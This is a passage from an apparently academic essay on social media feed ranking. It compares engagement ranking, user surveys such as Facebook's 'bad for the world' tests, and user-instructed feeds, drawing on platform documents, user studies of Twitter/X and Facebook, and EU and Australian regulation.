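The objection so far assumes that designers try to understand users and sometimes fail. A more cynical version is that they decide what to demote and then look for a survey question that supports the decision. Cunningham and colleagues, whose group includes platform staff as well as outsiders, provide some support for this. Several platforms told the workshop that they had tried different wordings to find questions whose answers matched their existing quality scores. The paper states that a company can experiment until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention.

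The wording of survey questions gives a company many ways to replace the user's reading with its own. Participants reported that people often answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make other people angry. Answers also often differ between whether they like a post and whether they think it is good for the world. Suppose a company wants fewer posts about party politics in its feed and tests four questions on the same users.

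| Share who answer yes | Posts about party politics | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you enjoy this?" | 64% | 60% |
| "Do you want more posts like this?" | 58% | 57% |
| "Was this worth your time?" | 55% | 61% |
| "Is this good for the world?" | 30% | 58% |

Political posts will rise slightly if the company ranks by enjoyment and sink if it ranks by the last question. The answers are all honest and the questions are all reasonable, but whoever chooses the question largely determines the result. A bigger sample wouldn't help, because the differences in the table aren't due to chance.

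Companies have good reason to compare surveys with quality scores. If trained raters call a page clickbait and its readers say it wasted their time, each measure supports the other. But the agreement is evidence for the score only if the company would have revised the score had readers disagreed. If the company discards survey questions until one agrees with the score, the agreement doesn't show whether the score was right.

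Users' answers can also affect ranking in ways the question's wording doesn't suggest. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to "worth your time" to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Most people would welcome that, but "worth your time" doesn't mention accuracy, and users who answered had no reason to think they were voting on misinformation.

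### Facebook's "good for the world" survey

In the best-documented case, Facebook asked people in 2020 whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", a question about the posts' effect on the world and not about the user. According to an internal document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook asked this to support models that would demote posts and so reduce unwanted negative experiences. They also report a claim by former Facebook employees that the company chose this wording because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Their source for this is an earlier piece by Cunningham, a former Facebook employee, so it is an insider's account and not independent confirmation, but the internal document does show that Facebook had demotion in mind.

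*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), published in the New York Times that November, reported what happened next, drawing on employees and on a summary of the results from Facebook's internal network. The survey showed that users were more likely to call posts bad for the world when those posts had reached a great many people, which alarmed some staff. A team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts in the feed. The experiments were called "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability.

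In early tests, the model reduced the amount of objectionable content people saw, as the team wanted, but people also opened Facebook less often. The company counts these visits as "sessions", and its executives watch the figure closely. According to the summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions." The team then ran a second experiment, in which it demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds than in the early tests, and neither sessions nor time spent went down. Facebook approved this version.

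A company spokesman told the newspaper that Facebook never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who talked to reporters had no authority over such decisions. The article doesn't report how much sessions dropped or how much weaker the second version was than the first.

The story only partly fits the objection. Facebook does seem to have picked a question with demotion in mind, and the question sounded more innocent than its purpose. But the usual fear is that designers will impose their own idea of the good on users who would rather have something else, and here the designers backed away from theirs when people visited less. Nothing in the article suggests that users changed their minds about what was bad for the world between the two experiments. The company changed how much their opinion counted, and users' behaviour limited how far it could go.

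Defenders and critics of engagement ranking will disagree about the fall in sessions. What people meant by their answers is also unclear. A user who calls a report of a massacre "bad for the world" may mean the massacre, the report or the comments underneath, and may also think it important that people see the report. *What on social media is bad for the world?*, which analyses later surveys of users of several platforms, points out that the basic answer doesn't show what kind of content people had in mind or what harm they thought it did. Those surveys therefore added follow-up questions, but a demotion model trained only on the basic answer lacks the information they provide.

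### Designers who defend their goals openly

Facebook made another change that month without consulting users. After the election, staff told Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were spreading widely, and he agreed to give more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score that Facebook assigned to publishers. The change made CNN, NPR and the New York Times more visible, and Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible. Some employees wanted to keep the "nicer news feed", but executives said it had always been temporary.

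Ranking by engagement involves decisions of this kind too. In 2021, Facebook stopped counting predicted comments and shares when it ranked political posts. A company that gave up interpreting people would have no neutral feed to return to, just as a cafeteria has to put some food at the front of the counter. This is a good answer to critics who think that any interpretation by a designer is illegitimate, because their objection would rule out every ranked feed. It doesn't justify a particular interpretation, though, and designers can still be asked to defend the one they chose.

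One way to answer this objection is for designers to commit to an aim beforehand. *Dependent Variables*, the measurement plan for a research competition called the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, required the designers of each new ranking system to specify whether it was mainly meant to affect conflict, information or well-being. Participants would then see in-feed survey questions only from that category. A team that tried to reduce conflict and failed could not later claim that it had aimed to improve well-being. Platforms could similarly publish the question wordings they rejected along with the one they kept, and show how the feed would differ under each. Outsiders could then see whether a demotion depended on one convenient question. The public knows about the "bad for the world" tests because someone showed the results to a newspaper.

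Disclosure doesn't settle what a feed should be for, and some designers would rather argue about that directly. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* calls for recommender systems with more nuanced goals and treats turning those goals into data as a problem to solve openly. The distinction these designers need is already in the literature on nudges, where Sunstein separates nudges meant to help the person choosing from those meant to protect others, such as fuel economy labels that draw attention to the environment. Infante and colleagues likewise set aside campaigns against littering and late tax payments, because people who litter aren't making a mistake about their own interests. The argument over such campaigns is about transparency and democratic accountability, and it doesn't require showing that people who litter secretly want to use a bin.

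Most of the "good for the world" programme, like a rule against littering, concerns harm to other people. Somebody who enjoys a false story about discarded ballots may be right that they enjoy it, and the harm, if there is any, falls largely on others. A company could openly demote the story on those grounds, but it would then have to explain why a private firm should decide what is good for the world. A survey of users might help justify the decision, but only as an opinion poll, and the demotion would also affect users who had answered the other way.

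Companies have a reason to avoid that conversation. Cunningham observed that they prefer to justify such decisions by what users want, and the November article shows why. According to two people who knew of the discussions, Facebook limited a model for demoting "hate bait", posts that provoke a flood of hateful comments, after its policy team found that wider use would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of the work, disputed this account and said the model could have punished publishers unfairly for what their followers wrote. Either way, the staff were making a political judgement, or something that would look like one, and it would have been easier to attribute it to users.

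The objection is hardest to answer when a company already has a goal, finds a survey question whose answers support it, and presents the result as what users want. How often this happens is unknown, since the only evidence is a few leaked documents and some insiders' accounts. Users can't tell either. The nurse whose feed no longer shows celebrity divorces doesn't know whether they disappeared because of a survey answer tapped at midnight, other users' answers, or the opinion of gossip held by someone at the company. Another survey wouldn't resolve this, because the company would have to interpret that answer too.

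## The case for letting users instruct the system themselves

Supporters of this approach want recommender systems to follow users' instructions, whether users press a button, move a slider or write a sentence. The nurse, for example, could ask the app to hide stories about celebrity divorces on weeknights and show them without limit on Sundays. The company would no longer have to choose a survey question or treat a single tap at midnight as evidence of what the nurse wants on reflection.

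Supporters of letting users instruct the system think it addresses problems with ranking by engagement and ranking by surveys. Ranking by engagement gives people more of what they can't resist, but someone who knows their own weakness can ask in advance not to be shown tempting posts. Ranking by surveys leaves a designer to interpret the answers, whereas a person who mutes a word has made the decision themselves. Someone who gives an instruction also knows that it is meant to change the feed, and can take it back if they don't like the result.

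Following an account is one way to instruct the system, and social media once relied heavily on it. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide, the main feed on every major app now consists mostly of posts from accounts the user never chose to follow. Instagram, for example, put recommendations at the end of the feed in 2020 and mixed them into it a year later. Following an account therefore determines much less of what a person sees than it used to, and platforms have been adding other ways for users to say what they want.

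### From "show less" to a written request

Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, lists about 20 controls across Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Some set rules. If a vegetarian adds "steak" to a list of hidden words, Meta hides suggested posts with that word in the caption or hashtags. A user can also "snooze" all suggested posts for 30 days. Other controls only give the system evidence. Meta says that pressing "Not interested" informs the recommendations, but the user can't tell how much it affects them.

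Facebook's "Show more" and "Show less" buttons also served as evidence of users' preferences. Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) said that "Show more" would temporarily raise the score of a post and others like it. Because the buttons produced far less data than likes did, Meta (2022) trained a model to predict people's preferences, much as platforms do with survey answers.

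Instagram's Your Algorithm lets users see and edit part of what the system has inferred about them. It shows each user a list of topics compiled from their activity, and they can remove topics or add others. They can enter things they want to see less of in a separate field, but they can't use it to ask for fewer ads, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*. Instagram began testing the tool on Reels in October 2025. It extended the tool to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June, according to Hutchinson's (2026) *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. At the US launch, Social Media Today quoted Meta's Chris Cox as calling it "a big step towards a more controllable experience".

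In February 2026, Threads, Meta's text-based network, introduced a tool that accepts requests in ordinary language. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), users type "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want more or less of, and Threads adjusts their feed for three days. Other users can repost a request to apply it to their own feeds. The tool suits someone who wants basketball posts during a big game, or no posts about a series they haven't finished. It works less well for a recovering drinker who wants fewer posts about wine, because the request is public.

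TechYes' *Meta threads dear algo algorithm* reports that after three days, a user who wants the change from a Dear Algo request to last has to interact with the new posts. The tool's effect is therefore temporary, and ranking then depends on engagement again. PPC Land noted that Meta had not explained how it weighs these requests against other signals, or what it does when two of them conflict. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* reported that Threads added Your Algo, which builds on Dear Algo, in June.

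Facebook's version followed on 13 October 2026. Meta promised "an algorithm you can actually talk to" (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). Users describe what they want in their own words, a language model interprets the request, and the recommendations change within the same session. Facebook may also ask follow-up questions about what a user liked or disliked.

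Meta combines users' plain-language requests with the signals it already uses (Trattner, 2026, *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*). When a user adds an interest, Meta gives that topic extra weight for a limited period (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*). Even an explicit request therefore works more like evidence of what the user wants than a rule the system must follow.

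Meta also draws on conversations that users never meant as instructions. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise the posts and advertisements they see. Someone who asks the assistant how to get red wine out of a sofa has told Meta something in plain words, but hasn't asked to see posts about sofas.

### When a later click contradicts the instruction

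Trattner, who researches news recommenders, describes a person who spends two weeks reading everything about a serious illness while a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and both friends move on, but the feed may keep showing articles about the illness. The person can now tell the app to stop. It is harder to decide what the app should do if the same person opens an article about the illness a month later.

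The answer depends on whether the instruction is a rule or one more term in the value formula. Take a reader who asks for fewer disaster videos. A flood video scores 1.8 on predicted engagement, and a report about a local school scores 1.1. If the platform subtracts 1 from disaster videos because of the request, the flood video drops to 0.8 and the school report comes first. Then a river near the reader's home bursts its banks, and the reader spends an evening watching footage of it. The prediction for flood videos rises to 2.4. Even after the subtraction they score 1.4, so they return to the top of the feed, although the reader never withdrew the request. (These numbers are invented.)

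A defender of engagement would say the system was right, because the evening's viewing is more recent than the request. People also forget their instructions. Someone who banned football during a bad season may want it back when their team starts winning, and may not remember why the feed has none.

People often ask for less of something because they expect to click on it. In the terms of the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the request comes from the user's deliberating side, while the clicks come from both the deliberating and impulsive sides. If clicks can cancel a request, it will fail soonest for the people who find the content hardest to resist, who had the most reason to make it.

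Trattner proposes letting users say which kind of instruction they are giving. Current tools don't always distinguish between requests to see less of a topic, pause it for a month, or exclude it until further notice. TikTok, for example, says that its topic controls don't remove subjects entirely. Trattner would let a "show less" setting adapt to later behaviour, as long as the setting's meaning is clear. But a pause should last for its stated time unless the user deliberately ends it, even if they read a related article.

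Trattner also wants people to be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest of their profile. Instagram already offers a general reset, but it then personalises from whatever the user does next, so it may rebuild the interest the user wanted to lose. When a user suspends an interest, such as disaster videos, platforms should also explain what they will show instead.

A drawback of firm exclusions is that every mistake in classifying a post lasts as long as the exclusion does. The reader who excluded disasters might miss a useful post about which roads are closed. Trattner would limit the damage by not applying exclusions to searches or followed accounts, so a reader could still get flood news from the local paper. Outsiders could check whether platforms follow such rules by testing whether an excluded topic comes back early and whether "show less" makes a topic appear less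 often.

### An interview about the feed

All this depends on people being able to say what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that many can't without help, because they don't foresee the choices involved. Someone who asks for "funny posts" may not think to specify how much sarcasm they will tolerate. Someone who asks for sports news, meaning American football, may get a feed full of soccer.

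The researchers built an interviewer based on a language model that asks one question at a time, first about what the feed is for, then about topics, and finally about qualities such as tone. After each answer, users mark how much the preference matters, from "mildly preferred" to "essential". The system then writes a detailed specification, which the user can correct. A language model uses the specification to discard irrelevant posts and score the others. The feed does not use engagement, the author or the post's age.

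To test the interviewer, the researchers recruited 400 people in the United States who regularly used X and paid them $11 each for about 40 minutes. Each participant thought of several feeds they might enjoy, picked one, and described the posts it should contain. This description was used to produce the baseline feed. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to make a second feed in one of two ways, aiming for 200 people in each group. One group had the interview. The other wrote a new description using a structured form, with prompts to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel and what they wanted to avoid.

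The system drew both feeds from the same stock of 20,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. Participants saw their two feeds side by side in random order. They rated the top 20 posts in each on a seven-point scale, and then said which feed they preferred:

| | Interview group | Structured form group |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred their second feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
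| Preferred the baseline feed | 29% | 28% |

The interview feeds did significantly better than the baseline, while the feeds from the structured form did not. Some participants said that their two written descriptions produced almost the same feed. Apparently, the guidance alone was not enough, and people needed someone or something to ask them about the particular feed they had in mind.

Ratings of individual posts improved less than one might expect from the 48%. Participants liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the baseline feeds. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more liked post and one fewer disliked post. Ratings in the structured form group did not differ reliably from the baseline.

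People who had been interviewed also rated their baseline posts lower than the other group did. Popowski and colleagues think the interview may have made them more exacting. If so, helping people work out what they want could leave them less satisfied with ordinary feeds.

More detail did not always help, and 29% of the interview group preferred the feed from their first, unaided description. Some found the interview feed repetitive. One participant asked for Star Wars posts in both descriptions but got more of them from the first, probably because the pool of posts contained few good matches and the extra conditions diluted the main one. A larger pool, or a warning when a request is too narrow, might reduce this problem.

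The baseline was the participant's own description, so the study doesn't show that people prefer an instructed feed to the one X gives them. The participants also judged their feeds in a single session, so someone who wanted factual updates about the Buffalo Bills, with no fan excitement, couldn't find out whether they would still want that on the evening of a big win.

### The model that reads the request

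One participant asked, in two sentences, for "unbiased news" from reliable sources. After the interview, the specification filled most of a page. It focused on the United States, gave the highest scores to short summaries with a link to a reputable source, and penalised posts that urged readers to call their representatives. The participant may well have wanted all of this, but the system proposed many of the distinctions in its questions, which often included example answers.

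This brings back the objection that the designer's interpretation replaces the user's. Popowski and colleagues expect people's first ideas about a feed to be vague and unstable. If they are right, an interview partly creates the preferences it records. Someone who has never thought about the tone of sports updates may say "factual" because the question offered it as an option. With different examples, the same person could have ended up with a livelier feed.

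The system also has to match a user's words to posts, and somebody has to decide what each category covers. One of Meta's controls limits recommended political content, which the company defines as posts potentially related to things like governments, elections or certain social issues. A user who limits politics to avoid election arguments may not expect to lose posts about a hospital closure. A language model may also interpret a post differently from the user, as GPT-4o often did in the study by Epstein and colleagues.

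Even so, users have a better chance of catching a misreading when they give an instruction than when they answer a survey. When one participant asked for news of "my community", the interviewer asked which city or region, and the participant said northeast Ohio. A platform that guessed from survey answers might never have found out. Trattner wants interfaces to explain how they have interpreted a request so that users can correct mistakes. A user who asked for "less politics" could then see that the system had counted the hospital closure as politics, and correct it.

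Letting users instruct the system works only for the parts that the platform is willing to show. A user can check a list of topics, but not whether a request carries enough weight to outrank a prediction that they will watch a video to the end. On Facebook, Meta sets that weight. Users could notice that a topic keeps coming back, but they would not know whether the model had misinterpreted their request or Meta had given it too little weight.

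### Hardly anyone opens the settings

Instructions can help only the people who give them. Most of the platforms at the workshop on non-engagement signals told Cunningham and colleagues that no more than a few percent of users used ranking controls other than following accounts. One platform raised participation up to tenfold by making a control easier to find or prompting people to use it. Internal Meta documents from 2022, made public in a court case, described young users who rarely changed their settings and found it "overwhelming" to try to change their notifications.

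A 2021 Meta document that came out in the same case, brought by Massachusetts, gives figures for a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72% of people turned the setting on when they had to do it themselves, but 35% left the counts hidden when Meta hid them by default.

The second figure also means that 65% of people brought the like counts back, so a majority did change a setting when they disliked the default. Critics of user controls can still cite the result as proof that the default matters far more than the choice. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 34% of people would have kept whichever default they got, so the default decided the matter for about a third of users. People may also find it easier to notice that something familiar has vanished than to look for an option they have never seen.

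The default probably has a larger effect for a feed than for a visible feature such as like counts. Users can't see the posts that a different ranking would have shown them, so they have to suspect that a better feed is possible before they look for a way to get it.

Some workshop participants thought a generative AI assistant that takes written requests might help with low uptake, because people's wishes are too varied for a fixed set of buttons. Others doubted that users who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. In the feed-elicitation study, the people who were interviewed did not find it especially tiring. They reported less frustration than the group that used a structured form, and both groups averaged 4 or less on a scale from 0 to 20. But they were paid about $15 an hour, so unpaid users may be less willing to put in the effort.

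Because few people use controls, a platform can also offer them without losing much engagement. Social Media Today pointed out that letting people choose their topics could reduce viewing of Reels, but expected that most people who want more control wouldn't use it. A company could then advertise the control while the great majority of its feeds stayed the same.

Platforms can use feedback from the few users who give it to improve recommendations for others. At Facebook, negative reactions were about 0.5% as common as positive ones, according to a 2022 analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The company used feedback such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post to train a model that predicted dislike. Adding the model to the ranking raised the "worth your time" survey measure by 3.3% and cut the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10%.

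That is a good result, but most of the people whose feeds changed had given no instruction. The company used other people's complaints to predict what they would complain about, as it does with survey answers. Letting one person's complaints affect other people's feeds also gives users a reason to misuse the controls, for instance by reporting an opponent's posts to hide them from everyone else. Some platforms therefore limit the influence of these signals or have looked into scoring each user's trustworthiness.

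### What the law requires

European law gives users some power to choose how a feed works, but little to instruct it in detail. Trattner summarises two provisions of the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 27 requires the platforms it covers to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and any ways users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to reach that setting directly and change it. Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user.

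A platform could meet both requirements with a clear explanation and a chronological feed. Neither article contains a general right to a full reset, and Trattner would like new legislation to make explicit pauses and removals last. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors come closer to this by recommending complete and permanent resets, and feedback controls with quick, direct and lasting effects. Under that standard, a teenager who asked to see no more diet videos would not have to repeat the request every three days. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them to help assess whether platforms are meeting their duties to protect minors.

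Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that the Australian government was moving ahead in September 2026 with a proposal to make algorithmic feeds opt-in, so people would get a chronological feed unless they asked for something else. The new default would reach the many users who never open the settings. Meta and other companies object that people say they prefer chronological feeds but then use them less, as the experiments with these feeds also found.

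The proposal would only partly satisfy someone who wants users to instruct the system. People who chose the algorithm would have made an active choice, which few can be said to have made today. But anyone who did nothing would get a newest-first feed because the government had picked it, and would still not have said what they wanted to see.

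## Do engagement-ranked feeds depart from what users say they want?

Surveys, sliders and written requests are worth using only if engagement ranking shows people something other than what they say they want. Three groups of researchers have tested this on real feeds without the platforms' help, two on Twitter (now X) and one on Facebook. All three found a gap, but it was much wider for some kinds of post than for others. The Twitter and Facebook results were opposite on one important point.

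### Ten tweets from each feed

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked people about their feeds one tweet at a time. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, and covered the page while it worked so that nobody saw the tweets in advance. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. People could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

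Participants then went through both sets of tweets in one shuffled list. For each tweet, they answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. They also judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was, how the tweet made them feel, and whether it was political. If it was, they said which way it leaned and whether it expressed hostility towards the opposite side.

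In a preprint of the same title, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) also published the full breakdown of answers:

| "Do you want tweets like this?" | All tweets, newest first | All tweets, Twitter's algorithm | Political tweets, newest first | Political tweets, Twitter's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 63% | 65% | 60% | 56% |
| Indifferent | 24% | 22% | 24% | 22% |
| No | 13% | 13% | 16% | 22% |

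Across all tweets, people rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations (SD) higher than the newest tweets, which is a very small difference (0.2 SD is usually called small). They rated its political choices 0.18 SD lower than the newest political tweets. The two feeds contained about the same number of political tweets, so people must have rated the algorithm's choices on other subjects higher.

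In this study, the algorithm increased the share of wanted tweets by only two percentage points, which is surprising given how much less people use Twitter without it. Someone who reads more tweets, with the same share of wanted ones, gets more wanted tweets in total, which could be an argument for ranking by engagement. But they also get more unwanted tweets and have less time for anything else.

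Participants saw anger in 62% of the political tweets the algorithm chose, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed, and hostility towards the opposite side in 44%, compared with 37%. Tweets from the algorithmic feed also made people feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD. GPT-4 separately labelled the tweets' emotions and politics and produced a similar pattern, so the extra hostility wasn't just a result of how partisan readers interpreted the tweets.

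Milli and colleagues predicted that the tweets the algorithm chose would leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings partly by whether users come back. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

The audit measured the combined effect of everything Twitter did to its ranking, so some of the difference between the feeds may not have come from predicted engagement. Tweets by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 1,387 times in the algorithmic feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones. They made up about one in twelve of the tweets the algorithm chose. The newsletter Platformer reported during the study that Twitter had artificially boosted Musk's tweets, which Musk denied.

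The chronological feed is also easy to beat because it is biased towards frequent posters. The news agency Reuters appeared in it 532 times but only 14 times in the algorithmic feeds. People rated the algorithm's choices barely higher than this feed, which is weak evidence that the algorithm shows them what they want.

### A feed built from the answers

To see how a feed based on people's answers would look, Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether that person had said they wanted them, then kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. Nobody used this feed, and the analysis was exploratory and not registered in advance.

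They also tried a variant with a different rule for ties. When a person had given two tweets the same answer, the one without hostility towards the opposite side went first. The table compares all three rankings with the chronological feed, in SD:

| | Twitter's algorithm | Ranked by answers, random ties | Ranked by answers, less hostile tweets win ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the reader wanted the tweets | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
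| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship of the tweets | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility towards the opposite side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

The numbers in the first row are large partly because the researchers chose the tweets using the same answers they then used to score the feed. A real platform would have to predict those answers, which would be much less accurate.

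The other effects can also look larger than they are when expressed in SDs. These SDs measure how much people's averages over a whole feed differ, and those averages vary less than ratings of single tweets. The 0.47 SD increase in anger, for example, is a rise from 0.35 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted removed most of the anger, partisanship and hostility that Twitter's algorithm had added, but the result was less encouraging when Milli and colleagues examined which hostile tweets had been removed.

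Suppose a Democrat's feed contains two tweets attacking Republicans and two attacking Democrats. She says she doesn't want the attacks on Democrats, and the system replaces them with tweets about gardening. The number of hostile tweets has halved, but the feed is more one-sided because both remaining ones attack Republicans.

Similarly, in the simulation, the fall in partisanship came almost entirely from showing people fewer tweets by the other side, and the fall in hostility came from showing them fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The simulated feed also did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how it made people feel about either side.

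In this study, engagement ranking showed left-leaning users a larger share of tweets from the other side, the opposite of the echo chambers critics often accuse it of creating. Right-leaning tweets made up 8% of the political tweets in their chronological feeds and 16% in their algorithmic ones. For right-leaning users, the share of left-leaning tweets was 21% in both. Ranking by users' answers would therefore have removed some of their contact with the other side. The loss would depend on what the removed tweets contained, since some may insult the user's party without making an argument.

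Milli and colleagues caution that they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter had picked around half of those for engagement. People might welcome civil tweets from the other side, but the pool may have contained few of them. A platform with a thousand or more candidate tweets could look for them.

The variant with the different rule for ties shows that even twenty tweets left some room for improvement. On average, about two tweets appeared in both feeds, leaving roughly 18 different ones. People wanted about 64% of the tweets, or 11 of those 18, so the average participant had more than enough wanted tweets to fill a feed of ten. The first simulation chose among them at random. The variant chose among them to avoid hostility, and people wanted the resulting tweets just as much, without being given more tweets from their own side.

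However, the participants hadn't asked for less hostility. The researchers added that goal, and used it only to order tweets that people had rated equally. As with Sunstein's health plans, somebody has to choose for a person who would be content either way. A designer who acts only in such cases overrules nobody, and so is harder to accuse of paternalism. But the number of ties depends on the survey. When it offers only three answers, people say "yes" both to tweets they would be sorry to miss and to tweets they mildly like. A ten-point scale would leave the designer fewer ties to break.

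### Values and replies on X

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with people's values rather than with their opinions of particular posts. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed the Schwartz values inventory and installed an extension that collected posts from their "For you" and "Following" feeds. A language model trained on human ratings then estimated which of the inventory's 19 values each post expressed.

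The researchers first compared each person's ranking of the values with how often those values appeared in posts by accounts the person followed. The average correlation was 0.30, so people tend to follow accounts that express values like their own.

They then examined which values made one of these posts more likely to reach the "For you" feed. The average correlation between this pattern and people's own values was −0.15. X's algorithm tended to promote posts that expressed tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and to hold back posts that expressed caring and dependability. This didn't match what most participants said mattered to them.

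Despite this negative correlation, people's feeds could still contain more of the values they hold most strongly. Suppose someone values caring more than tradition, and caring appears in 30% of the posts by accounts they follow, and tradition in 10%. If the algorithm changes these shares to 26% and 13%, it has shifted the feed away from the person's values, but caring still appears in twice as many posts as tradition. The measure also covers only posts from followed accounts, whereas "For you" includes posts from others.

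The mismatch was mostly among Democrats. To look for a cause, Epstein and colleagues recorded what participants liked, reposted and replied to over the following 24 hours, and compared the values in those posts with the participants' own:

| Correlation with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
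| What X's algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

In a second study, the figure in the last row was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. So the algorithm was roughly neutral towards Republicans' values, and the gap between the parties appeared in both studies.

People liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies didn't follow the same pattern, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Only 6.8% of the recorded interactions were replies, yet the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At the maximum weight, 7 replies count for 189 and 93 likes count for 93, so the replies make up about two-thirds of the total. Someone who mostly likes posts they agree with and occasionally argues with a stranger could therefore end up with a feed full of posts from strangers they disagree with, and replying to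 those posts would bring more of them.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The analysis of individual behaviour used 961 interactions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those interactions were replies, there were only about 65 replies, divided between two parties. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

The difference between the parties could also have other causes. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*) that there might be more right-wing content on X, or that Democrats might be more likely to engage with posts they disagree with. Even an algorithm that treated all users the same could produce such a gap. For example, it could promote posts about tradition to everyone, which would suit users who value tradition and annoy those who don't.

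Some accounts of the study go beyond its data. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford HAI, which partly funded the study, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. But likes and reposts made up 93% of interactions, and on average they went to posts that matched users' values. The article's claim may be true of some replies, which made up the other 7%.

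X has since changed how it treats replies, according to Nikita Bier, its former head of product. On 18 August 2026, the day after the paper came out, he posted that the claim that the algorithm favoured replies was "no longer true". Bier said the company had known that angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait (posts designed to provoke), so the previous month it had multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 when the post came from a friend. He said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but his post included no data to support the figure. In Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, the reporter said they hadn't noticed an improvement.

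If Bier is right, X fixed much of the problem by changing how it weighted one kind of engagement, without needing to survey anyone about individual posts. Defenders of engagement ranking could fairly cite this as evidence that the method can be fixed without being replaced. But reply counts don't show that an angry reply is a bad sign, so somebody at X had to decide that people who replied angrily to a post didn't want more like it.

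It is also unclear how much a mismatch with people's values matters to them. In the slider experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, people's values only roughly predicted the feeds they designed. A feed that matched values perfectly might be stifling. Epstein told 404 Media that "value echo chambers" were a frightening prospect. He admitted having no data, but guessed that many people want to see a variety of content and talk with those who disagree.

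### Friends' posts on Facebook

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) looked at race and religion instead of politics. They reasoned that if people are more prejudiced when they act quickly, an algorithm that learns from fast behaviour, such as scrolling through a feed, should pick up biases that its users wouldn't endorse on reflection.

They first tested this in an online experiment in which 981 people chose films that strangers had supposedly recommended. The researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested their race and gender. People with 15 minutes to choose were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if its recommender seemed to belong to their own group. The difference was 3.1 points among people with only five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds. But in a second experiment with 753 white men, neither the rushed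 nor the unrushed group showed a significant preference, so the evidence that haste increases bias is mixed.

For the Facebook study, 662 American users shared their screens on a video call. They went through the first 60 posts in their feeds and rated those from people rather than companies, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). An interviewer recorded each poster's apparent race. Facebook tended to rank posts higher when users wanted them more. But among posts that users wanted equally, those by people of the user's own race were 1.19 places higher on average. In a similar study of 200 users in India, which compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places.

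A difference of about one place in a list of 60 is small. The shares are easier to interpret. Agan and colleagues also asked 104 of the Americans about the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race had written:

- 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see
- 50.5% of the first ten posts that Facebook showed them
- 59.9% of the last ten posts they had interacted with

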